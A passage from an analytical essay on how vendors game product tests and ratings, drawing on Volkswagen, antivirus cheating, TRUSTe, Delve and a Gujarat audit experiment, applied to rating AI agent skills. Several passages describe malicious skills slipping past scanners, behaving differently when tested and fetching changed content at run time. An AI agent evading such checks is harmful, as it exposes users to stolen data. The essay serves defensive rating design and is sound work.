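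The standard emissions test would have found nothing wrong with a Volkswagen, even one bought anonymously from a dealer. Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press that researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by testing cars on the road, and that critics had faulted the EPA's tests for being predictable.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers that it might test any car under any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. The letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), warned that this could take longer and put more miles on the test cars. According to Good Morning America, Christopher Grundler, the head of the agency's transportation office, said, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are."

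A vendor can also tune a product to a test without breaking any law. Days after sanctioning Qihoo, the same three laboratories revoked the 2015 awards of Tencent, another Chinese company. According to the statement in Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015), all recent public versions of Tencent's antivirus products contained optimisations clearly meant to improve their scores in AV-TEST's speed test. The optimisations did little for ordinary users and might have weakened their protection.

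AV-TEST had earlier described an unnamed product that skipped certain files and programs because of their names. A reader of Cluley's site, a former antivirus developer, blamed the test, arguing that the testers could have defeated this trick in seconds by giving the files random names. The test probably was weak, but that doesn't excuse a vendor for exploiting it.

Testers can make tuning harder by using cases that vendors haven't seen. Under its *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026), the Polish foundation AVLab collects new malware several times a day from public feeds and decoy computers. This takes work, because AVLab has to run each sample for nine minutes on an unprotected machine and apply more than 100 rules to confirm that it is harmful. Scores also become harder to compare over time, since a product may do worse in March than in January only because the March samples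 were harder.

Hidden samples don't help much if the vendor can recognise the tester. Under AVLab's plan, vendors who publish threat statistics should leave out data from AVLab's tests, for instance by recognising its server's IP address. This stops the tests from skewing the statistics, but a dishonest vendor could use the same address to give the tester special treatment.

### Monitoring extensions in use

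Hidden cases for an extension would be tasks, accounts and files that the vendor hasn't seen. Zenity offers a free service that activates a skill in a contained environment with bait passwords and records what the agent does. According to Zenity (2026), this catches skills that look harmless when a scanner only reads them. Zenity has an interest in saying this because it sells security for agents, but the argument is sound. Still, a clean run only shows how the skill behaved under those conditions. It could behave differently in real use, as Volkswagen's cars did outside emissions tests.

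Monitoring skills in daily use is like testing cars on the road rather than in a lab. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users lets their agent report which servers each skill contacts, and each report has a 5% chance of exposing a malicious skill. A malicious skill with 50,000 users would have 50 people reporting and about a 92% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Half of the skills on ClawHub have been downloaded no more than 515 times, and with 515 users the chance would be less than 3%. Monitoring therefore works best for popular skills, and only after people have started using them. It also requires users to share records that may reveal private details about their work.

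Test results also need to have consequences. Grundler told the European Parliament that testing cars in use must come with the authority to enforce the rules, according to Fortune (2016). Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, or about $7,300 per American car. A company with factories and a brand has a lot to lose. The GitHub account behind the copied Paperclip skills showed its first public activity on 2 July 2026, and its creator could abandon it without losing anything. Raters of extensions can't count on penalties to deter anonymous vendors, so they depend more on detecting bad extensions early.

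### Why extensions are easier to game than cars

Most of a skill is plain language, so a safety test can't measure a physical quantity the way an emissions test does. The same instruction can be harmless in one skill and dangerous in another, and it can be worded in countless ways. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a report on Snyk's survey, warns that simple prompts to a language model are not enough to judge such instructions.

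Carmakers must certify a car before selling it, while many skills change too often for anyone to test them carefully. A skill can even change what it does without a new version if it fetches its content each time someone uses it, as the money-radar skill did.

Vendors can also practise on some of the tests, since anyone can run Cisco's scanner or SkillSpector on a draft before submitting it. An honest developer who adds a warning because SkillSpector flagged that one was missing has probably made the skill safer. But attackers can practise too, so published error rates may be too optimistic. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills that were never tested against it beforehand. If half of all attackers use it to revise their skills until they pass, it catches only 45% of malicious skills in practice. The security company AIR has already got a deceptive test skill past every scanner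 it tried, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

If a rater kept its scanner's code private, vendors would find it harder to practise against the scanner, but outsiders couldn't measure its accuracy, as with the three skills.sh auditors. A rater could instead publish its scanner and keep a second check private. Vendors could still practise on the public scanner, but passing it wouldn't guarantee a good rating.

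### Downloads and stars

Download counts and stars (similar to "likes") don't test a skill's safety, although many users take popularity as a sign of it. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features of a skill, including downloads, stars, the number of versions and the number of files, predicted that it would still be on ClawHub at a later date. None had a stable relationship with staying listed.

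Downloads were the least consistent. The table's measure runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if skills that stayed listed tended to have more downloads.

| Skills examined | Downloads and staying listed |
|---|---|
| Archived sample from March | −0.19 |
| All skills in June | +0.20 |
| Skills in June that were created by 20 March | −0.35 |

A safety score that rewarded downloads based on the June figures would have been wrong for the older skills in the same catalogue. The study gives no support for using popularity as a proxy for safety. It doesn't directly show that popular skills are no safer, because skills can disappear for reasons unrelated to safety and about 98% of those listed in June were still there in July. Stars and comments are also too rare to be of much use, as 78% of listings had neither.

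Even a reliable signal would become less reliable once a rater used it in a score. Xiong and Zhang cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Popularity makes up 20% of PointGuard AI's grade for MCP servers. In the earlier example, a new server with a popularity score of 5 got 53 points overall. If its vendor raised the popularity score to 100 with fake or paid-for attention, the total would rise to 72, which is a change from an F to a C on an ordinary school scale, without any change to the server's code.

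Malicious skills can become popular without anyone noticing what they do. Zenity found one with more than 250,000 installs that had reached the top 150 of a leading marketplace while going undetected for several months. A rater can use download counts to decide what to test first, as long as the counts don't affect the verdict.

### Secret tests and a vendor's right to know the method

Vendors have good reasons to dislike secret tests. NSS Labs gave CrowdStrike's Falcon a poor rating after testing it with the wrong settings, and a vendor that can't find out how a test worked can't point out such a mistake. A secret test could also hide a rater's bias against a competitor. But a vendor that knows every detail in advance can design its product to behave well only during the test. Volkswagen did this by programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and fully turn on their pollution controls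 only then.

The EPA's letter suggests a way to satisfy both sides. Carmakers knew the emissions limits and that the agency might test under any normal driving conditions, but not which ones it would choose. A rater of extensions could similarly publish what an email skill may and may not do, how it tests for compliance and how it reaches a verdict, while keeping the test messages, accounts and files secret.

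AMTSO has tried to write a compromise between disclosure and secrecy into its testing standard. The 2019 version requires testers to announce their plans at least five business days ahead and to describe their methods and where their samples come from. They should tell vendors enough to show that the samples are relevant, but not enough to let a vendor influence the result. They may give a range of up to three months for the start date, and they don't have to agree when a vendor asks to be left out.

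Of the 15 people in the working group listed in that version, ten came from companies that sell security products and only two from test laboratories, so vendors had a strong say in how much notice they would get. The rules still forbid vendors to change a product during a test to influence the result, or to add features that apply only to known test environments.

AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) shows the standard, now at version 1.3, in use. The laboratory MRG Effitas announced its test of eight products on 20 May, began on 26 May and published the results on 24 August with the exact version of each product. Six days' notice gives a vendor ample time to rewrite a skill, though perhaps not to redesign an antivirus program. Raters of extensions should therefore publish their method permanently but give no notice of individual tests.

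Raters could also publish a large set of test cases and choose from it at random. Suppose a rater publishes 500 cases for email skills, and one skill behaves well in only 400. If the rater draws five cases, the skill has about a one in three chance of passing them all. With 20 cases, the chance falls to about 1%. A vendor could prepare for all 500, but if those cases cover normal use well, the easiest way to pass may be to make the skill safe. This works only if the skill can't detect that it is being tested, so the rater would still have to hide its accounts and network addresses.

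A vendor who fails should be able to see the evidence. AMTSO advises testers to use only samples that they can later give to vendors for checking or back with adequate evidence. But revealing a test case makes it less useful, because vendors can prepare for it next time. If 1,000 vendors appealed each year, each saw a different case, and each case took an hour to replace at $50 an hour, the rater would spend $50,000 a year on replacements. Showing several vendors the same case before retiring it would reduce that cost, but the earlier vendors might tell the later ones about it.

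## How ratings become too generous

Vendors often choose which ratings to show, so users may see ratings that are too high even if no vendor can game a test. Economists call it rating inflation when ratings are more favourable than deserved. Some raters cause it by knowingly lowering their standards, but it can also happen when every rater is honest.

### The best of several honest ratings

Suppose a skill deserves 74 out of 100 for safety. Two honest raters score it, and each makes a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, as likely to be too high as too low. Each rater gives it 74 on average, but if the vendor shows only the higher score, users see 78.5 on average. Getting several ratings and showing only the best is one form of rating shopping.

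The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations. The higher score is therefore too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, or 4.5 points. This excess grows with the number of raters. The last column shows how often the vendor could advertise a score of at least 80.

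| Raters consulted | Average excess (standard deviations) | Average excess (points) | Chance of a score of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 | 92% |

A vendor gains less by choosing the more generous rater when the raters make the same mistakes. If half the variance in two raters' errors is shared, the excess in the chosen rating falls from 4.5 points to 3.2.

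In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) used a model of this kind to explain inflated credit ratings before the financial crisis. Bond issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone couldn't explain why ratings had become too high only recently. They suggest that the cause was more complex assets. Honest agencies give similar ratings to a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by shopping around. Their ratings differ more as assets become more complex, which puts the highest rating further from the truth.

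If the error in the example were 2 points instead of 8, the excess with two raters would fall to 1.1 points. Scanners for agent extensions disagree so often that they are probably much closer to the complex case.

Users could correct for shopping by subtracting 4.5 points from the best of two scores, or 6.8 from the best of three. But they would need to know how many raters the vendor had consulted, and a vendor who is hiding a bad score won't tell them. Subtracting the same amount from every score would be unfair to vendors who had asked only one rater.

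### Raters who inflate on purpose

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model rating agencies that may knowingly call a bad asset good. An agency weighs the fee against the damage to its reputation if the asset fails, much as in the incentive condition for Common Criteria laboratories. Agencies have more reason to inflate ratings when many investors take ratings at face value, and during booms, when bad assets are less likely to fail and expose the agency. A second agency can make the problem worse, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can buy the other's.

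The two models call for different remedies. Publishing every rating removes the bias if raters are honest, but if they inflate on purpose, it may only show users three lenient verdicts instead of one. Penalties for wrong verdicts could deter deliberate inflation, but they can't stop a vendor from picking the highest of several honest scores. Charging the same fee for a pass and a fail removes the immediate reward for leniency, though a rater may still be lenient to win repeat business.

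### Whether competition makes ratings worse

Car owners in New York State can choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state restricts what garages may charge, so they can't easily compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local rivals passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

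The study's findings suggest that garages pass dirty cars because a driver whose car fails can easily go elsewhere. The study was observational and didn't retest the cars, so it can't show which passes were wrong. But the number of tests makes chance an unlikely explanation, and garages lost customers whose cars they failed, as one would expect if drivers shop for a pass.

Ratings can also drift upward without any rater changing its standards. Suppose two honest raters start with the same number of customers. One fails 14% of its customers each year and the other fails 4%, and half of those that fail move to a rater outside the pair. After ten years, the strict rater has 48% of its original customers and the lenient one has 82%. The lenient rater's share of their combined customers has risen from 50% to 63%, so the average rating is more generous.

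The evidence from credit ratings is more disputed. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant agencies, Standard & Poor's and Moody's. In industries and years where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, although the average difference was only a fraction of one step on the rating scale. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. These weaker predictions matter more than the small rise in ratings, which might have occurred because companies deserved higher ratings.

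Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same question and found no evidence of inflation once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries that would have had higher ratings anyway. The emissions tests are therefore better evidence. They are also more similar to safety checks on extensions, because the car's owner chooses the garage that passes or fails the car.

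Competition can also raise standards. When Standard & Poor's began competing with A.M. Best in rating insurance companies, it applied stricter standards, according to a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012). Strong insurers sought the second rating because it set them apart from weaker ones that A.M. Best had put in the same category. This works only if customers know which rater is stricter. Drivers in New York had no such reason to want a strict test, because a pass from any garage was equally valid.

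### When reputation keeps raters honest

Defenders of private ratings argue that a rater's business depends on its credibility. If its badge appears on too many bad products, users will ignore it, and vendors will then stop paying for it. A rater that plans to stay in business should therefore avoid lenient ratings.

The argument is sound if users find out that a product was bad, connect the failure with the rater that passed it, and change their behaviour in large enough numbers for vendors to notice. The rater also has to value its future income more than the extra business it could win now, which may not be true of a start-up that is short of money or hopes to be sold soon.

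A credit agency's mistakes are easier to notice than an extension rater's, because bond defaults are public, whereas users seldom trace a stolen password to an extension. Privacy seals for websites had a similar problem, because users who received junk mail seldom knew which site had shared their address.

### The TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe, the best-known privacy certifier, up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal. They displayed the seal, often on pages where users signed up or paid. The US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

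*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer. The study covered roughly half a million of the most-visited websites, as ranked by an American internet provider. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

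| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A TRUSTe seal should have made users slightly more suspicious, because it multiplied the odds that a site was untrustworthy by about 2.2. By contrast, a pass from the language-model scanner in the Monash audit of ClawHub is at least weak evidence of safety, because it multiplies the odds that an extension is bad by about 0.48.

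Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, meaning that the less trustworthy sites were the most eager to get a seal. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site may gain many sign-ups. A rater can therefore reject some bad applicants and still end up with members that are less trustworthy than the average site.

The same could happen with a voluntary badge for extensions. Suppose a rater used the Monash scanner. If vendors of bad extensions were more than 2.1 times as likely to apply as other vendors (1 ÷ 0.48), extensions with the badge would be worse on average than those without one. Marketplaces that scan every extension avoid this problem because vendors don't decide whether to apply.

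TRUSTe's low standards probably also contributed. It relied heavily on sites' own descriptions of their practices, and it earned a fee only when it certified a site. A fact sheet that Edelman cites lists only two revoked certificates in ten years.

BBBOnLine, a competing certifier, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its better result is some evidence that strictness helped, but it could be luck. If its 287 members had been no better than average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, with about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer. BBBOnLine's strict approach also attracted few customers. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman drafted the study, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

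### How a weak seal survived

Even if TRUSTe's seal was worthless or worse, some users may never have learned to ignore it. Edelman suggests that others learn slowly and continue to judge a seal by the sites that held it years earlier. TRUSTe's first members were mostly reputable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, so later members could benefit from their good name.

The slow-learner explanation predicts that the quality of members should fall over time, and the historical member lists fit that prediction:

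| Date | TRUSTe members | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2003 | 1,208 | 2.2% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The figure for 2006 is lower than 5.4% because it covers TRUSTe's whole member list, not only the popular sites in the main comparison. The trend is also less certain than it looks because SiteAdvisor didn't exist in 1998, so Edelman assumed that a site's later behaviour reflected its earlier behaviour. A dishonest site from 1999 that had closed by the time of the study might not have counted as untrustworthy, which would make the early members look better than they were.

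### TRUSTe's reply and the later federal case

Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The connection is a reason to look closely at the data, but it could explain the result only if SiteAdvisor had been harsher on TRUSTe's members than on other sites.

In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe conceded that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

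If SiteAdvisor raised more false alarms on complex sites, which have more to test and may be more likely to seek a seal, that could explain why TRUSTe members did worse than other sites. Edelman therefore compared only sites that had downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe members still did worse, but by a smaller margin.

TRUSTe's stronger objection was that it certified privacy practices, not general good behaviour. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. In that sense, the 5.4% isn't TRUSTe's error rate. But most users probably didn't know how little the seal covered, and TRUSTe used a customer testimonial to tell websites that it "built confidence" among visitors.

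Edelman had named four certified sites as especially bad. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme and that a third had never been certified and appeared on its member list by mistake. The fourth remained certified, and TRUSTe said the company would have to submit its tracking software to a new programme. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two departed sites had held certificates for at least 13 months and eight months. A comment posted on TRUSTe's blog on the company's behalf acknowledged that some companies had left the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. Public criticism therefore had an effect, but it depended on an outsider checking the sites.

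In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission brought its own case against TRUSTe, alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly rechecks of certified sites between 2006 and January 2013 while telling the public that it rechecked every site each year. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let customers keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process, without admitting the allegations. The case concerned missed rechecks and misleading statements, not the share of bad members, so it didn't establish that Edelman's comparison was right.

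### The allegations against Delve

A vendor of agent extensions may also show customers a SOC 2 report as evidence of sound practices. The report is an independent accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects its systems and data. The company describes its security measures, called controls, and provides evidence that they exist. The accountants are supposed to design their own tests, examine the evidence and reach their own conclusion. A "Type I" report covers whether the controls are well designed at one date, while a "Type II" report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

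Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for such audits. It promised to make companies compliant in days instead of months. In January 2026 one of its founders told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers (*The Delve Scandal*, Inc., 2026).

In March an anonymous author, DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, accused the company of fraud. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company gave customers invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, which obliging audit firms then signed without checking. Just two audit firms allegedly handled more than 99% of Delve's recent customers.

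The accusation against Delve relies partly on 494 leaked SOC 2 audit reports, 493 of which allegedly contained nearly identical text. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that all 259 Type II reports supposedly had the same conclusion and grammatical mistake. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and treats the unproven accusation as fact.

Delve denies the allegations. It says it provides a software platform and that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions. According to WeMoral, Delve also argues that draft templates are not the same as pre-filled evidence. In April, Delve's founders accused a "malicious actor" of buying access to Delve under false pretences and taking internal data.

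Delve's chief executive admitted that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. According to UDLAP, a Mexican university, TechCrunch reported that Delve would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free repeat audits. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, ended its relationship with the company. None of this is an admission that Delve or its auditors faked anything.

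Identical wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because accountants normally use standard language for their opinions. Identical test results from hundreds of companies would be harder to explain. The most serious claim is that conclusions were ready before customers had submitted any evidence. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes the leaked documents as drafts, so the reports' credibility depends largely on what the auditors did between the draft and the signature. Their working papers should show whether they ran their own tests.

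No regulator appears to have announced a charge or finding against Delve. WeMoral reports that a class action in California federal court names the company, but a complaint is also only an allegation. The latest official action on the wider problem is a May 2026 alert from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body whose standards govern SOC 2 reports. The alert is for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes it without mentioning Delve.

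The alert warns of firms whose SOC 2 engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. It tells reviewers that one engagement is often not enough to look at, and that if they see signs of elevated risk, they may compare several, often about five, from different partners in the firm. A copied report can look sensible on its own. The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews early in the process from 1 June. But according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in the programme need a review only once every three years, so a careless firm could sign many reports before anyone compares them.

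Whether or not the allegations are true, companies that buy SOC 2 reports have a reason to prefer an easy audit, because they often need a report to win large customers, who may check only that it exists. DeepDelver writes that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once a customer seemed ready to choose a competitor, and that Delve said none of its customers had ever failed an audit. Such a record should worry a buyer, who can't use an audit that nobody fails to tell careful companies from careless ones.

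### Badges that vendors embed themselves

A vendor of agent extensions can place a rater's badge on its own website or project page, as websites did with TRUSTe's seal. The vendor can also leave out bad ratings, and users can't tell a hidden rating from one that never existed. If the badge is an ordinary image, it can stay on the page after the rater changes its verdict.

A rater can fix the last problem by hosting the badge image on its own servers and linking it to a page with the current verdict, the date and the exact version. To reveal hidden ratings, it would have to publish a searchable list of everything it has rated, including failures and ratings that vendors asked it to withdraw. Users won't look up every badge, but an installer or a marketplace could do it for them.

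Selective display also makes a pass much less informative. Suppose three raters make independent errors, and each has the same 61% sensitivity and 81% specificity as the language-model scanner in the Monash audit. The last column shows how the verdict changes the odds that an extension is bad.

| What the user sees | Bad extensions that qualify | Good extensions that qualify | Odds multiplied by |
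|---|---|---|---|
| A pass from one rater that the vendor didn't choose | 39% | 81% | 0.48 |
| One pass, picked by the vendor from three verdicts | 77% | 99% | 0.78 |
| Three passes side by side | 6% | 53% | 0.11 |

A pass from a single rater roughly halves the odds that an extension is bad, while a pass the vendor picked from three verdicts lowers them by only about a fifth. Three passes would be strong evidence, but requiring them would exclude almost half of the good extensions. Real scanners share some blind spots, so three passes lower the odds by less than the table shows.

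### Small scoring sites

Small websites that score extensions make it easier for vendors to shop for ratings, because a vendor can compare many free scores and link to the highest. If ten sites' scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average.

A small rating site may also gain from being lenient even if it charges vendors nothing. Vendors link to good scores and ignore bad ones, so a lenient site gets more links and visitors. If it has no established reputation and few costs, it has little to lose when someone exposes a mistake.

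Several scoring sites may use the same scanner. The vendor then has less variety in scores to choose from, but users who see five good scores may think five raters have examined the extension when only one has. Each site should therefore name the scanner, its version and its settings, and say whether it checked anything else.

### Marketplaces that show every verdict

Because skills.sh shows the verdicts of all three of its auditors, a vendor can't advertise a pass from Socket while hiding a fail from Snyk, at least from users who get the skill there. This largely removes the bias in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. If vendors could choose which verdicts to show, even the strictest auditor would have little influence. Socket failed only 3.8% of the skills it scanned, so if all three had scanned the same skills, at least 96% would have had a pass to advertise.

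Even when a marketplace shows every verdict, a vendor can quote only the best one on its own website or publish on another marketplace with more lenient scanners. The marketplace can also shop for better ratings by replacing an auditor that fails too many popular skills. It could make such replacements harder to hide by announcing each change of auditor, giving the reason and keeping the old verdicts visible. If an auditor has no result for a skill, the marketplace should show "not checked", because users may otherwise assume the skill passed.

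Vendors can even shop for ratings with a single rater by submitting the same skill repeatedly, because scanners sometimes give different verdicts on identical files. If a scanner flags a bad skill 61% of the time and each attempt is independent, the vendor has a 39% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 77% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, the same as when shopping among three raters.

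To stop vendors from resubmitting the same files until they pass, a marketplace can store the verdict for each set of files and refuse to rate them again just because the vendor asks. But a vendor can change one comma and submit the files as a new version. The marketplace could compare each submission with earlier ones and send nearly identical files to a human reviewer after, say, the second fail. It could also show users how many attempts a skill needed. Three attempts may mean that an honest developer fixed two real problems, so the number is useful only alongside a record of what changed.

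## Ways to check the raters

A marketplace can make rating shopping harder by keeping every verdict, but it still has to trust the raters. The best evidence on how to make paid inspectors tell the truth comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent the results to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict, since they capped an audit team at 15 factories a year, barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off an auditor for a false report.

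Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost around $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this type of audit. A random 240 kept the old system, and the other 233 got a new one with four parts:

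1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, whatever the result.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which didn't compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these repeat tests "backchecks".
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

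Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | About 5.4% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checkers found there | 19% | 14% |

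Under the old system, auditors called 84.5% of readings compliant, while back-checkers called 55.7% compliant. The new system cut this gap, the false-report rate, by 81%. Dust readings still clustered just below the limit, which suggests that some false reporting continued. The old-system figure is less exact than it looks, because the researchers picked many of the factories under that system to cover auditors who worked under both.

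In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system than at one under the old system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for some of the average effect, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard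 deviations.

### Which parts made the difference

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some weaker evidence about its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence for back-checks, since auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-checker visited one of their factories.

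Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If someone checks their work but factories still choose them, auditors with a reputation for leniency still attract customers. Random assignment won't help if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

More inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the study's funders, gives preliminary results from a second experiment that raised government inspections from roughly two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The report suggests that there were still too many steps between an inspection and the threat of punishment. A marketplace that scanned extensions twice as often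 but didn't act on the results could see similarly little improvement.

The United States checks its financial auditors in a less radical way. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a separate board, the PCAOB, has been able to inspect the auditors' work and fine them. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the board's inspections found far fewer audits with insufficient evidence in 2025 than in 2024. The audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have become less strict.

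### A version for extensions

A similar scheme for extensions would need money that doesn't depend on the verdict. A fee on vendors would drive away people who publish free skills as a hobby, so a levy on marketplaces is more practical. At one cent per download, the 62.3 million downloads that ClawHub had recorded by 22 June 2026 would have raised $623,000. With a plausible set of prices, that would cover a year's work:

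| Task | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by an assigned rater | 1,000 extensions | $400 | $400,000 |
| Deeper second test | 200 extensions | $1,000 | $200,000 |

Automatic scans would still have to cover the rest of the catalogue. If a marketplace earns nothing from free skills, the companies that sell agents and language models could pay the levy, since they benefit when agents can do more.

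The fund would pay the same fee for a pass and a fail, and draw the rater at random after the vendor submits the extension. It would exclude raters that compete with the vendor, so Snyk wouldn't review Socket's skills. New versions should go back to the same rater for a year, because otherwise a vendor could keep resubmitting until it drew a lenient one.

Vercel could start such a scheme on skills.sh, where it already has three auditors. A marketplace has power similar to that of Gujarat's pollution board because it can refuse to list an extension, but it could also replace a strict rater. The fund would be safer with a separate non-profit that several marketplaces paid under multi-year contracts. Its rules should let it dismiss a rater for measured inaccuracy but not for strictness. A government agency could also run the fund and force marketplaces in its country to pay, though vendors could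 still publish elsewhere. Even in Gujarat, where the penalty could be closure, about three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year.

### When raters share the same blind spots

Back-checks are much better at catching false reporting than poor testing. Many pollution auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers even though their instruments worked. Raters of AI agent extensions often report their results honestly but rely on poor tests, which back-checks are less likely to catch.

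If a second tester back-checks 20% of all verdicts using the same scanner and language model as the rater, it will probably catch a rater that hid its own scanner's findings. But it will tend to miss whatever the rater's scanner missed and agree with the resulting wrong verdicts. If the tester instead uses different methods, makes errors independent of the rater's, and finds 61% of bad extensions, it has about a 12% chance (0.20 × 0.61) of exposing any one wrong pass, whether the rater was lying or mistaken. That is just above the 10% chance at which honesty paid in the first example of the incentive condition.

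Random assignment also achieves little if all the raters use the same model, because an attacker who found a way past that model could get a pass from any of them. Two raters that each miss 39% of bad extensions would both miss about 15% if their errors were independent, but if their errors were identical, they would both miss the same 39%. The fund should therefore make raters disclose which scanners and models they use, and assign second tests to people who also read the files and run the extension.

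Another difficulty is that bad extensions are rare. Polluting factories were easy to find in Gujarat, where more than 40% of readings were over the limit. But if a rater passes 1,000 extensions and 0.5% of them are bad, a 20% sample will contain about one bad extension, which is too few to estimate reliably how often the rater misses them.

Duflo and colleagues mention Rahman's theoretical proposal to check a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this because pollution varies on its own. A fund for extensions would need to do it, by giving raters extensions it already knew were malicious.

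### Public accuracy tests

A testing body could collect extensions, have experts label each one, hide the labels from the raters, and publish each rater's error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does something similar for face recognition. Developers submit their software, and the institute runs it on photographs they can't see and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

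Some raters won't share their software, but the tester could still check them through a marketplace. ClawHub already keeps each new release hidden while its checks run. The marketplace could put planted extensions through the same process and never publish them, so no user would be at risk. The planted extensions would have to come from ordinary-looking accounts, or raters might treat them differently.

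The test needs enough malicious extensions to give a reliable result. This is how precise the estimate would be for a rater that really catches 80% of them:

| Malicious extensions in the test | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
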